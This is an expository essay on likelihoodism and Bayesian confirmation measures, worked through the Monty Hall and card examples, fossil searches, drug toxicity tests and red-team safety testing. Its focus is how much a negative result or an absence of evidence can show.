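Likelihoodists can limit the problem by naming both hypotheses in advance. Each outcome that would favour H2 over H1 by a factor of at least k is at most 1/k times as probable under H1 as under H2. The probabilities of these outcomes under H2 add up to no more than 1, so if H1 is true, the chance of getting one of them is no more than 1/k. A card drawn from an ordinary deck will thus favour the ace-of-diamonds deck only one time in 52. The bound doesn't protect anyone who names the trick deck after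 seeing the card, yet the likelihood ratio is 52 in either case. Likelihoodists accept this because they think the strength of evidence depends on what happened, not on when somebody thought of a hypothesis. Frequentists want to control how often a procedure misleads its users, so the timing matters a great deal to them.

### Reducing favouring to confirmation

Bayesians can define favouring in terms of confirmation, so they do not need a separate theory of it. On this definition, E favours H1 over H2 exactly when E confirms H1 more than it confirms H2. Whether this definition agrees with the law of likelihood depends on how they measure confirmation.

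The probability ratio r matches the law of likelihood on both which hypothesis E favours and how strongly. Since r equals P(E|H)/P(E), and P(E) is the same for both hypotheses, r is greater for H1 than for H2 exactly when P(E|H1) is greater than P(E|H2), which is the law's condition for E to favour H1. Dividing r for H1 by r for H2 cancels P(E) and leaves P(E|H1)/P(E|H2), the likelihood ratio that the law uses to measure the degree of favouring.

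This result makes Peter Milne's 1996 defence of r particularly important. One of the five conditions from which Milne derived the measure is that E must confirm two hypotheses equally if it is equally probable under both. Likelihoodists will readily accept this condition, but people who prefer d or l won't, because they think it also matters how well each hypothesis's negation predicts the evidence. Milne's derivation therefore gives likelihoodists with Bayesian sympathies a good reason to choose r, but it has little force against anyone who already doubts the law of likelihood.

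Royall complained that Bayesian confirmation makes a comparison between two hypotheses depend on third hypotheses and their priors. Fitelson (2007), in *Likelihoodism, Bayesianism, and Relational Confirmation*, shows that this complaint does not apply to all Bayesians. The value of r for a single hypothesis depends on the others through P(E), but the comparison between two values of r does not. Only Bayesians who use a measure such as d or l disagree with the law of likelihood. They can reply that the comparison should depend on the other hypotheses, because evidence for a hypothesis should be evidence against its negation.

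### Monty Hall with unequal doors

Fitelson uses the Monty Hall puzzle to show how these accounts lead to different conclusions. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant guesses door 3. The host, who knows where the prize is, must open one of the other doors without revealing the prize, and chooses at random if both are possible. The host opens door 1. If the prize is behind door 2, the host had to open door 1. If it is behind door 3, the host was equally likely to open door 2.

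In the familiar version, each door is equally likely to hide the prize. If the priors are instead 0.35 for door 1, 0.10 for door 2 and 0.55 for door 3, the probability that the host opens door 1 is 0.10 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.375.

| Prize behind | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | d | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | −0.350 | 0 | 0 |
| Door 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.267 | 0.167 | 2.67 | 3.27 |
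| Door 3 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.733 | 0.183 | 1.33 | 2.25 |

According to r, l and the law of likelihood, the host's choice favours door 2 over door 3. According to d, it favours door 3, because when door 1 opened, its probability of 0.35 shifted to the other two doors and door 3 gained slightly more of it than door 2 did. But the odds of door 2 against door 3 doubled, from 2:11 to 4:11.

Suppose door 1 had a prior of 0.30 instead of 0.35, and doors 2 and 3 shared the rest in the same proportion as before. The posteriors of doors 2 and 3 would not change, but d would now be 0.159 for door 2 and 0.141 for door 3. A small change in the prior of the third hypothesis, a door now known to be empty, has reversed d's ranking of the other two. Royall's complaint seems justified if the question is only how the host's choice bears on door 2 as against door 3. It has less force if the question is which door's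 probability rose more, because that depends on how much probability was available.

The likelihood ratio l isn't immune to this either. With priors of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, it is 3.8 for door 2 and 5 for door 3. Fitelson ranks the accounts by how sensitive they are to priors, with the law of likelihood the least sensitive, d the most, and l in between. The Monty Hall case bears this out. Write p2 and p3 for the priors of doors 2 and 3. Some algebra shows that l favours door 3 when

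p3(1 − p3) > 4p2(1 − p2)

and d favours door 3 when

p3(1 − p3) > 2p2(1 − p2) + p2p3

Since p3 is at most 1 − p2, the right-hand side of the condition for d is smaller than that of the condition for l, as long as p2 isn't 0. Any priors that make l favour door 3 therefore make d favour it too, while some priors, such as those in the table, make only d favour it. No priors make the law favour door 3.

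### Cards that seem to break the law

The law of likelihood looks plausible in the Monty Hall case but much less so in another of Fitelson's examples. Someone draws a card at random from an ordinary deck and reports that it is a spade. Most people would say that this favours the hypothesis that the card is black over the hypothesis that it is the ace of spades, because a spade has to be black and is probably not the ace. According to the law, however, the report favours the ace of spades, because the probability of a spade is 1 if the card is the ace of spades and only 1/2 if it is black.

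The philosopher Stephen Leeds gives a similar example in which the evidence is that the card is an ace. One hypothesis is that it is the ace of hearts, and the other is that it is the ace of spades or the ace of clubs. Both make the evidence certain, so by the law of likelihood the evidence favours neither, although it seems to support the broader hypothesis more.

Some likelihoodists reply that the law applies only to hypotheses that can't both be true. Titelbaum attributes this restriction to Jake Chandler and Greg Gandenberger, and Gandenberger uses it to answer such objections in *New Responses to Some Purported Counterexamples to Likelihoodist Principles* (2015). The restriction rules out Fitelson's case as stated, since the ace of spades is black. But it doesn't help with Leeds's aces, and Fitelson's problem returns if we replace "black" with "black but not the ace of spades". The hypotheses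 are then incompatible, and the probability of a spade under the new one is 12/25, so by the law, the evidence still favours the ace. Yet learning that the card is a spade raises the probability of the new hypothesis from 0.48 to 0.92, and that of the ace only from 0.02 to 0.08.

Titelbaum built an example to avoid the same reply. In the card game Hearts, where players try not to score points, one player receives a card from a neighbour. The two of hearts would annoy this player a little, any other heart or the queen of spades would make the player furious, and the other 38 cards would do neither. Someone glimpses the card and sees only that it is a heart. The card is certain to be a heart if the player is annoyed, and has a 12/13 probability of being one if the player is furious. By the law, the glimpse slightly favours annoyance, although fury seems far better supported.

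| Evidence | Hypothesis | Likelihood | d | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spade | Ace of spades | 1 | 0.06 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Spade | Black | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 | infinite |
| Ace | Ace of hearts | 1 | 0.23 | 13 | 17 |
| Ace | Ace of spades or clubs | 1 | 0.46 | 13 | 25 |
| Heart | Annoyed | 1 | 0.06 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Heart | Furious | 0.92 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 36 |

In all three cases d and l agree with the common intuition, but r doesn't, as we would expect from its equivalence with the law.

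Sober replies by restricting the law in a different way. Anyone who knows what is in the deck can calculate objective priors and catch-all likelihoods, and Sober accepts that Bayesians can use them. Sober treats likelihoodism as a "fallback position" for cases where no such numbers are available. Eddington, for example, could work out how probable the eclipse photographs were under each of two theories, but not how probable general relativity was given the photographs.

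Titelbaum finds this unsatisfactory. Suppose a few unknown cards are missing from the deck, though not the ones named in the examples. There are no longer objective priors, so Sober would have to go back to the law, but the intuitions about spades and hearts are as strong as before. It is also odd to rely on the law where nobody can check it, after it has failed where people can. Titelbaum compares this to finding a magazine's article about one's home town full of mistakes and still trusting the magazine about distant countries. In Titelbaum's view, the underlying fault is that the law relies on how strongly the hypotheses imply the evidence, when support is about how strongly the evidence implies the hypotheses.

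### Setting the other possibilities aside

A likelihoodist could be bolder than Sober and deny that the law gets the Hearts case wrong. Thirteen cards would make the player furious and one would merely annoy. Seeing a heart eliminates only the queen of spades from these 14, so the odds of fury against annoyance fall from 13:1 to 12:1. Between these two moods, the glimpse counts very slightly against fury. Fury looks so well supported because a heart also rules out the 38 harmless cards. Those cards had a total probability of 0.73, and 0.67 of that probability goes to fury because most hearts are infuriating.

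This explanation works for any two hypotheses that can't both be true. Titelbaum sets the proof as an exercise. Let D be the claim that either H1 or H2 is true, and suppose that someone already accepts D. For this person, E raises the probability of H1 exactly when

P(E|H1) > P(E|D)

because raising a probability is a symmetrical relation. P(E|D) is a weighted average of P(E|H1) and P(E|H2), so P(E|H1) exceeds it exactly when P(E|H1) exceeds P(E|H2). The qualitative law of likelihood is therefore equivalent to saying that E confirms H1 *given that one of the two hypotheses is true*. Given D, the negation of H1 is just H2, so the pairwise likelihood ratio is also the value of l.

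A Bayesian can thus reach the law either by adopting r, which agrees with the law however many other hypotheses there are, or by setting the other hypotheses aside and using any of the usual measures. In the Monty Hall case, suppose the contestant already knew that the prize was not behind door 1. The priors of doors 2 and 3 are then 0.154 and 0.846. When the host opens door 1, the probability of door 2 rises to 0.267 and that of door 3 falls to 0.733. On all three measures, d, r and l, the host's choice confirms door 2 and disconfirms door 3.

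Chandler's *Contrastive Confirmation* (2013) compares four probabilistic accounts of contrastive support and concludes that the law of likelihood is preferable to the other three. The equivalence suggests one good reason to agree. If "E favours H1 over H2" means that E should shift someone's confidence from H2 towards H1, then the law is correct, and the card examples show only that people understand the phrase differently. They naturally treat the rest of the deck as still possible and ask which hypothesis E supports more overall.

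The other sense is also legitimate, and Titelbaum concludes that likelihoods alone can't capture it. Someone who glimpses a heart usually wants to know what mood to expect, and has no reason to assume in advance that the card was one of the fourteen bad ones. A pairwise comparison is correct but would be a poor guide for this person.

For likelihoodists, the likelihood principle is at stake here as well as the law of likelihood. The principle is the weaker claim that two results have the same evidential meaning if their likelihoods are proportional across all the hypotheses under consideration. Suppose one experimenter tosses a coin 12 times and gets three tails, while another tosses until the third tail and needs 12 tosses. If the coin has a chance t of tails, the likelihoods are 220t³(1 − t)⁹ and 55t³(1 − t)⁹. The first is four times the second whatever the value of t, so by the principle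 the two results have the same bearing on every hypothesis about t. Someone can accept this without agreeing that a ratio of likelihoods measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism* argues that several supposed counterexamples to the likelihood principle are objections to a quantitative form of the law.

### A weaker law

Likelihoodists and Bayesians can perhaps at least agree on the easy cases, which are covered by the weak law of likelihood. Under this law, E favours H1 over H2 if E is more probable under H1 than under H2 and less probable under not-H1 than under not-H2.

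The weak law doesn't apply to any of the troublesome examples. With the unequal doors, the host's choice is more probable if the prize is behind door 2 than if it is behind door 3, but it is also more probable if the prize is *not* behind door 2 (0.31) than if it is not behind door 3 (0.22), so the weak law has no implications. When the doors have equal priors, these last two probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5, and the host's choice favours door 2 according to the weak law.

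It is easy to see that l obeys the weak law, since the numerator goes up and the denominator goes down. The probability ratio obeys it because it obeys the full law. For d, write u for P(E|H) − P(E) and v for P(E) − P(E|not-H). Then

d = uv / [P(E) × (u + v)]

When E confirms a hypothesis, u and v are both positive and d increases with each. Under the conditions of the weak law, H1 has the larger u and v, so it also has the larger d. The same reasoning works with the signs reversed when E disconfirms both hypotheses, and if E confirms only one, that one must be H1.

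Fitelson called a slightly stronger version of the weak law "a crucial common feature" of all Bayesian conceptions of relational confirmation. *Unfolding the grammar of Bayesian confirmation* (Festa and Cevolani 2017) shows that it isn't universal. The paper begins with three undemanding requirements: formality, final probability, and the condition that every hypothesis gets the same score on evidence that is certain to be true. The odds difference, which is the posterior odds minus the prior odds, meets these requirements. The paper's counterexample uses two hypotheses that can both be true.

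| | P(E\|H) | P(E\|not-H) | Prior | Posterior | Odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| H2 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

H1 does better than H2 on both likelihoods, so by the weak law E favours H1. But the odds difference is larger for H2, whose odds rose from 1.13 to 2, than for H1, whose odds rose from 0.47 to 1.25. Subtracting odds gives a higher score to the hypothesis that was already more probable. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 scores 900 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 scores only 8, which is a good reason not to use the odds difference as a measure of evidence.

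Festa and Cevolani have a less artificial-looking example in which confirmation is a reduction of improbability. If a hypothesis has a probability of 1/10, we can say that its improbability is 10. Their measure is the prior improbability minus the posterior improbability:

1/P(H) − 1/P(H|E)

In the counterexample to the weak law, E reduces the improbability of H1 from about 3.23 to 3 and that of H2 from 10 to 9.75. H2 therefore scores higher (0.25 against 0.23), although H1 again does better on both likelihoods.

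This measure breaks the weak law, and when two hypotheses predict E equally well, it even gives the higher score to the one whose *negation* predicts E better. For the engineers' negative result, "safe by design" would score 0.58 and "safe by luck" 2.9, while d and l are both greater for "safe by design".

Festa and Cevolani anticipate the objection that any measure with this consequence is a bad one, and reply that intuitions about confirmation are too unreliable to settle the matter. They also connect the weak law to a Popperian preference for bold theories. Suppose two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, and more probable than it would otherwise be. Someone who admires bold theories might give more credit to the less probable hypothesis. Festa and Cevolani report that this principle is inconsistent with the intuitions behind the weak laws of likelihood, so any argument for rewarding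 boldness is an argument against those laws.

They are right that the weak law doesn't follow from their basic requirements, but it can still be a reasonable additional requirement, and d, r and l all satisfy it. A person can also admire a theory for its boldness without thinking that its success is stronger evidence of its truth. The case for dropping the weak law therefore seems weaker than the case for dropping the odds difference and the reduction of improbability as measures of evidence.

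### From favouring to belief

The quantitative part of the law raises a further problem. A card favours a trick deck by a factor of 52 and a medical test favours a disease by a factor of 47.5, but it isn't obvious that the card is the stronger piece of evidence. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* recounts that Hacking came to doubt such comparisons, arguing in 1972 that a likelihood ratio doesn't represent the same degree of "evidential significance" from one application to another. The paper accepts this, but aims to calibrate the ratio so that a given value represents the same strength of evidence in every application.

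For Bayesians, a likelihood ratio of 52 means the same thing in every application, because it always multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by 52. This interpretation is less useful to likelihoodists, because odds require priors, which they adopted likelihoodism to avoid.

Likelihoodism's avoidance of priors also leads to the complaint that it doesn't help people decide what to believe. Gandenberger (2016) develops this complaint in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, while acknowledging that the approach attracts some methodologists because it avoids important objections to frequentist methods. Tokhadze (2022) replies in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* that a broadly likelihoodist framework can still guide comparative belief (greater confidence in one hypothesis than in another), even without well-grounded priors.

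Forming a comparative belief can require very little prior information. Suppose a regulator has no idea how probable it is that the engineers' system is safe, but is sure that safety is at least as probable as the detectable fault. After the negative result, safety must be at least 20 times as probable as that fault, whatever the exact priors were. But the likelihood ratio of safety to the hidden fault is only 1.05. If the regulator had no view before the tests about whether safety was more probable than the hidden fault, the negative result will hardly help the regulator form one.

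## How much does a negative result show?

A likelihood ratio of 1.05 is very weak evidence, but it is above 1. The engineers could have known this before running any tests, because a failure would have counted against safety, so the absence of a failure must count in its favour. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle": no test can support a hypothesis without some risk of counting against it. If P(E|H) is greater than P(E|not-H), then P(not-E|H), which is 1 − P(E|H), must be less than P(not-E|not-H).

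The principle settles only the direction of the evidence. One outcome of a test may be far stronger evidence than the other.

### Evidence that seems to count both ways

The forensic psychiatrist in Dawes's case, who took both an accusation and its absence as signs of a father's guilt, violated the risk principle. A similar theory would be consistent, though. Suppose that a child may accuse the father, deny that anything happened, or say nothing, and that violence really does frighten some children into denials. With some invented probabilities:

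| Child's response | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Ratio in favour of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Denial | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Silence | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 |

An accusation and a denial now both confirm guilt, but silence favours innocence by a factor of 3.5. If the court learns only that the child made no accusation, which could mean either denial or silence, the evidence favours innocence by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The psychiatrist can keep the theory about denials only by naming some other response that would have favoured the father's innocence.

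Companies can make the same mistake with safety tests. They may present a clean result as a sign that the product is safe, and a failure as a sign that their testing is thorough. A failure may well confirm the second claim, but it can't confirm that the product is safe if a clean result would also have confirmed that.

### The slogan and its history

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which many scientists repeat, contradicts the risk principle if it is taken literally and someone has looked for the evidence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the phrase to an 1895 dispute about boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them there. Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors, and asked why nobody had found the ridge of debris that a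 large glacier leaves at its front. Thomas Sheppard replied with the saying, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

Two years later, Bell himself argued from an absence of evidence. Some geologists thought that the land had once been under the sea and that floating ice had dropped the boulders. Bell objected that the sea would have left traces in innumerable places, and that geologists had found hardly any. His argument is reasonable because, if the sea had covered the land, a search for its traces would very probably have succeeded.

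*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens 2011) gives three conditions for an argument from absent evidence to work. The hypothesis must not already be certain, the missing evidence must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the reasoner must take account of everything they know. For example, the absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend staying there always covers the tracks up.

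For a lack of evidence to count against a hypothesis, someone must also have looked for evidence. If nobody has studied a drug's side effects, the lack of reports is equally probable whether or not the drug is harmful, so the slogan is true in that case. Strevens adds the example of a fossil expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the site. A safety report that lists "no known failures" could describe a system that passed demanding tests or one that nobody tested.

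Statisticians often use the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to warn about small studies. A trial that finds no significant difference between a drug and a placebo may simply have had too few patients to detect one. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) treats a Bayes factor close to 1 as absence of evidence, and one well above 1 in favour of no effect as evidence of absence. By this test, most of the null-result studies and replications that the paper examines provide no substantial evidence either way.

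### Sober's fossils

Sober used the question of whether two living species have a common ancestor to examine how much a failed search can show. If they do, and evolution is gradual, a creature intermediate in form must once have lived. If they have separate ancestries, there is still some probability *q* that an intermediate form lived. Under either hypothesis, if one did live, an expedition has probability *a* of finding its fossil.

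The probability of a find is therefore a if the species have a common ancestor and qa if they don't. A find favours common ancestry by a factor of

a / qa = 1/q

and a failed search favours separate ancestry by a factor of

(1 − qa) / (1 − a)

The chance of detection, a, cancels out of the likelihood ratio for a find but not the ratio for a failed search. If q is 0.1 and a is 0.2, a find favours common ancestry by a factor of 10, while a failed search favours separate ancestry by a factor of only 0.98/0.80, or 1.225.

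A find is the stronger evidence when 1/q is greater than (1 − qa)/(1 − a). Multiplying out and dividing by 1 − q gives

a < 1/(1 + q)

When q is 0.1, the find is stronger evidence unless the expedition's chance of detection was more than 91%. Since q can't exceed 1, a find is always stronger if that chance is below one half.

Sober concludes that the slogan is false but often close to the truth, because treating a small difference as none does little harm. We can use the formula to find when the difference stops being small. Suppose doctors run a trial to find out whether a drug is toxic. If it is, some patients will certainly suffer liver damage. If it isn't, some patient will still suffer liver damage from another cause with probability q. The doctors detect any damage with probability a.

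| Chance of detection, a | Damage found, q = 0.1 | No damage found, q = 0.1 | No damage found, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The second column gives the ratio in favour of toxicity, and the last two give the ratio in favour of safety. If doctors notice liver damage, the evidence for toxicity is equally strong whether they were careful or careless. But careless doctors who notice no damage have almost no evidence of safety. For a negative result to favour safety by a factor of 20, the doctors need a detection rate of about 95%, whether q is 0 or 0.1.

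The last column applies to the engineers' tests, because a safe system never fails them. Their negative result has a likelihood ratio of 3.6, which corresponds to a 72.5% chance that the tests would expose an unsafe system.

### False alarms

In Sober's model, nobody finds a fossil of a creature that never lived. Safety tests can raise false alarms, so a more general formula needs two separate rates. Let q1 be the probability that the test reports harm if the system is dangerous, and q0 the probability that it does so if the risk is acceptable. A report of harm favours danger by q1/q0, and a negative result favours acceptable risk by

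(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour. Suppose that a team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Its failure then favours acceptable risk by a factor of 9. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, and still against 90% of dangerous ones, its failure favours acceptable risk by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are illustrative. To measure q1, testers must see how often their methods expose a model that they know to be dangerous. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

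With two rates, a find is stronger evidence than a failure to find exactly when q1 + q0 is less than 1. Sober's condition is the special case in which q1 is a and q0 is qa. For the less discriminating red team the sum is 1.75, so its failure is stronger evidence than its success. Its success favours danger by a factor of only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06.

Kaur also compares a clean result on a set of 520 prompts with a result containing exactly one harmful output. If a risky model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, the clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as the single harmful output, measured on a logarithmic scale. At these rates both results favour the acceptable model, because a risky model would produce about five harmful outputs on average and an acceptable one between two and three. At lower rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, a clean result favours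 the acceptable model by a factor of about 1.7, while a single harmful output favours the risky one by a factor of about 1.2.

Positive results are much weaker evidence when the false-alarm rate is unknown. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) examines this problem in the search for life on other planets. In its analysis, nine negative searches are enough to strongly favour the hypothesis that no planet has life, but strongly favouring the positive hypothesis takes about a thousand times as many searches, even if every one gives a positive result.

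A simplified calculation explains why. Let f be the share of planets that have life and c the unknown false-alarm rate. Suppose that the search never misses life and that, if there is any life, every value of f is equally probable. The probability of nine negative results is (1 − c)⁹ if no planet has life and (1 − f)⁹(1 − c)⁹ if a share f does. The false-alarm rate cancels, and the average of (1 − f)⁹ over all values of f is 1/10, so the results favour lifelessness by a factor of 10. If all nine results are positive, however, c doesn't cancel, because the results could mean either that every planet has life or that the instrument gives a positive result wherever astronomers point it. If every value of c is also equally probable, a factor of 10 in favour of life requires more than 12,000 positive results in a row.

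### Strevens on objective evidence

Strevens thinks Sober makes the people who repeat the slogan look disingenuous, because on Sober's reading they say "no evidence" when they mean "weak evidence". Strevens proposes that they mean absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. Evidence is objective in this sense to the extent that scientists agree on the likelihood ratio.

Finding a fossil is practically conclusive evidence for the simple hypothesis that an intermediate form once lived, because nobody could find its fossil if it hadn't. Scientists can agree on this without agreeing how probable the find was. But the probability of a failed search, if the creature did live, depends on its habitat and habits, whether any remains fossilized, and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists will assign different probabilities to all these things. They may therefore agree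 that a failed search counts against the creature's existence, but disagree about whether the creature probably never lived or the expedition didn't look hard enough.

The same contrast appears when the hypothesis is common ancestry. Strevens breaks a find down into three events: the creature lived, it left a fossil, and the expedition discovered the fossil. If the last two are equally probable under both hypotheses once the creature has lived, their probabilities cancel in the ratio for a find, and only the first event still matters. In Sober's notation, scientists who disagree about a can still agree that this ratio is 1/q, but they can't agree on the ratio for a failure to find a fossil, (1 − qa)/(1 − a). The probability of failing to find a fossil is as objective as the probability of finding one, since each is 1 minus the other, but a cancels only in the ratio for a find.

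If so, no amount of fruitless searching would be scientific evidence that something doesn't exist, unless the search covered every possible place. Strevens offers this as an interpretation of the slogan and admits that the doctrine may go too far.

It does seem to go too far, because scientists can agree on a useful minimum without agreeing on an exact value. The ratio for a failed search rises with *a*. If everyone accepts that *q* is 0.1 and that *a* is at least 0.9, everyone should accept that the failure favours absence by a ratio of at least 9.1. If their estimates of *a* vary from 0.1 to 0.5, they can still agree that the ratio is between 1.1 and 1.9, and so that the evidence is weak. Engineers can often estimate *a* better than palaeontologists can, because they can plant known faults in a system and count how many the tests expose. This doesn't settle how the tests would do against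 faults unlike the planted ones.

The ratio 1/q can be subjective too. Strevens thinks scientists can agree on q when they compare common ancestry with a particular theory of separate ancestry. If the alternative is merely that common ancestry is false, q is an average over many theories, some of which nobody has formulated.

Brewer has a different objection to Sober's account, which is that geologists sometimes treat a failure to find something as evidence even when they had little chance of finding it. Blueschist, for example, is a rock thought to form where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, and geologists have found none much older than a billion years. Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began around then. Others reply that older blueschist may have eroded, or that a hotter Earth recycled its crust too quickly to preserve it. Brewer thinks geologists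 should treat the absence as evidence because doing so prompts them to investigate these explanations.

That is a good reason to study blueschist, but an argument can be useful for planning research without making its conclusion more probable. Stern's own reasoning fits Sober's account fairly well. He points out that erosion should affect different kinds of rock differently, yet the amounts of three kinds rise and fall together over time, and that traces of plate tectonics survive from an even earlier period. Both are arguments that the missing rocks would have survived, and so that a is higher than his critics think.

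### Why an expected result moves belief so little

The difference measure d has an asymmetry of its own, which follows from the fact that the prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not-E) × P(H|not-E)

Subtracting P(H) from both sides gives an identity, which *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives step by step:

P(E) × d(H, E) + P(not-E) × d(H, not-E) = 0

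The two possible changes in probability, each weighted by its chance of happening, cancel out. People can't expect a test to make them more confident on average, because if they could, they should already be more confident. The more probable outcome must therefore produce the smaller change. If a test has a 99% chance of finding nothing, finding nothing can change the probability of safety by only 1/99 as much as finding something would.

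In one of Sober's examples, the probability of finding a fossil is 0.009 if the species have a common ancestor and 0.001 if they don't. With an even prior:

| Outcome | Probability | d for common ancestry | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil found | 0.005 | 0.400 | 0.002 |
| No fossil found | 0.995 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

A find has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of common ancestry, and a failed search has one of about 1.008 against it, so here the failed search provides almost no evidence against common ancestry by either d or l.

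For the engineers, a failure had a probability of 0.29 and would have lowered the probability of safety by 0.60. The negative result had a probability of 0.71 and raised it by 0.245. For each result, the probability multiplied by the size of the change is about 0.174. In general, a negative result cannot raise the probability of safety above P(S)/P(N), and it reaches that limit only when safe systems always pass.

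A negative result that everyone expected can still be strong evidence. The result can be almost certain because the tests are poor or because the system was almost certainly safe, and the value of l differs greatly between these two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a theorem that if a hypothesis guarantees some evidence, then d, l and Z all give the hypothesis less confirmation the more probable the evidence was. This theorem applies to a single hypothesis with a fixed prior, so it does not show that expected results are always weak evidence.

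Suppose that a system has a 0.99 probability of being safe, and that safe systems always pass.

| Chance that the tests expose an unsafe system | P(N) | d | l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.9901 | 0.0099 | 100 |

Either way, the engineers are at least 99% sure that the tests will find nothing, and d is less than 0.01. But the good tests cut the probability that the system is unsafe from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand, while the poor tests leave it almost unchanged. This difference could matter a great deal for an aircraft or a reactor. A negative result is weak evidence, as measured by l, when it was probable *even if the system was unsafe*.

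There is a balance for l as well, but it uses different weights:

P(E|not-H) × l(H, E) + P(not-E|not-H) × l(H, not-E) = 1

Each product on the left is the probability of that outcome if H is true, so the two add up to 1. This also shows why l can't be above 1 for both outcomes.

### "No toxic effects were observed"

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that arguments from ignorance are legitimate inductive arguments, and that the textbook examples are just weak ones. Logic textbooks have long treated the argument as a fallacy, and their standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Yet people readily accept an argument of the same form, that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects.

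Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare two arguments: "Drug A is toxic because a toxic effect was observed" and "Drug A is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed". They use the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that a toxic drug produces a toxic effect in the test, and its selectivity, which is the probability that a harmless drug doesn't. They score each argument by the posterior probability of its conclusion. If n is the sensitivity, s the selectivity and h the prior probability that the drug is toxic, the positive argument scores higher when

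h² × n(1 − n) > (1 − h)² × s(1 − s)

If h is 1/2 and the test is better than chance, the positive argument is stronger whenever selectivity exceeds sensitivity. Hahn and colleagues think many clinical and psychological tests meet this condition, which would explain why negative arguments usually seem weaker.

But a posterior measures firmness, which depends partly on the prior. The table compares the posterior with d and l for a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a selectivity of 0.95. The scores in each row are for the conclusion that the result supports.

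| Prior probability of toxicity | Result | Posterior of the conclusion | d | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Toxic effect | 0.64 | 0.54 | 16 |
| 0.1 | No toxic effect | 0.98 | 0.08 | 4.75 |
| 0.5 | Toxic effect | 0.94 | 0.44 | 16 |
| 0.5 | No toxic effect | 0.83 | 0.33 | 4.75 |
| 0.9 | Toxic effect | 0.99 | 0.09 | 16 |
| 0.9 | No toxic effect | 0.35 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

With an even prior, the positive argument is stronger by all three standards. When the drug was probably harmless, the negative argument has the higher posterior, although the test added only 0.08 to it. For this test, the negative argument has the higher posterior whenever the prior probability of toxicity is below about 0.35. When the drug was probably toxic, d ranks the negative argument higher, because a negative result was less expected than a positive one. Only l gives the same ranking at every prior, with 16 for the positive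 argument and 4.75 for the negative one.

### Experiments on arguments from ignorance

In Oaksford and Hahn's first experiment, participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and were more convinced by fifty tests than by one. Hahn and colleagues then tried other topics in their Experiment 1. Seventy-three students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues about privatising public transport, cloning, environmental laws and how children acquire language. In each dialogue, one speaker already had some belief, and the other offered a reason to be more certain. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the first speaker should now be.

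| What the experimenters varied | Mean rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Type of argument | Positive: 4.53 | Negative: 4.27 |
| Source | More reliable: 5.58 | Less reliable: 3.21 |
| Speaker's earlier belief | Stronger: 4.47 | Weaker: 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction the Bayesian account predicts. But the gap between positive and negative arguments was only about a quarter of a point, while the reliability of the source made a difference of more than two points. The negative arguments were also not clear examples of a failed search. In one dialogue, a research body reported either that privatisation was beneficial or that it wasn't. A report that something isn't beneficial is different from a report that somebody looked for benefits and found none. Participants rated how convinced the speaker should end up, so their answers can't show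 whether people judge the strength of evidence by d, by l or in some other way.

The second experiment dealt with the objection that arguing from missing evidence may be a fallacy only when the conclusion is that something exists. The argument about ghosts has this form, whereas "Nobody has found side effects, so there are none" concludes that something is absent. Hahn and colleagues reply with the example of a staff picnic, whose organiser reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is very weak evidence that he is coming if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everyone has answered, he must be coming. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how complete the replies are.

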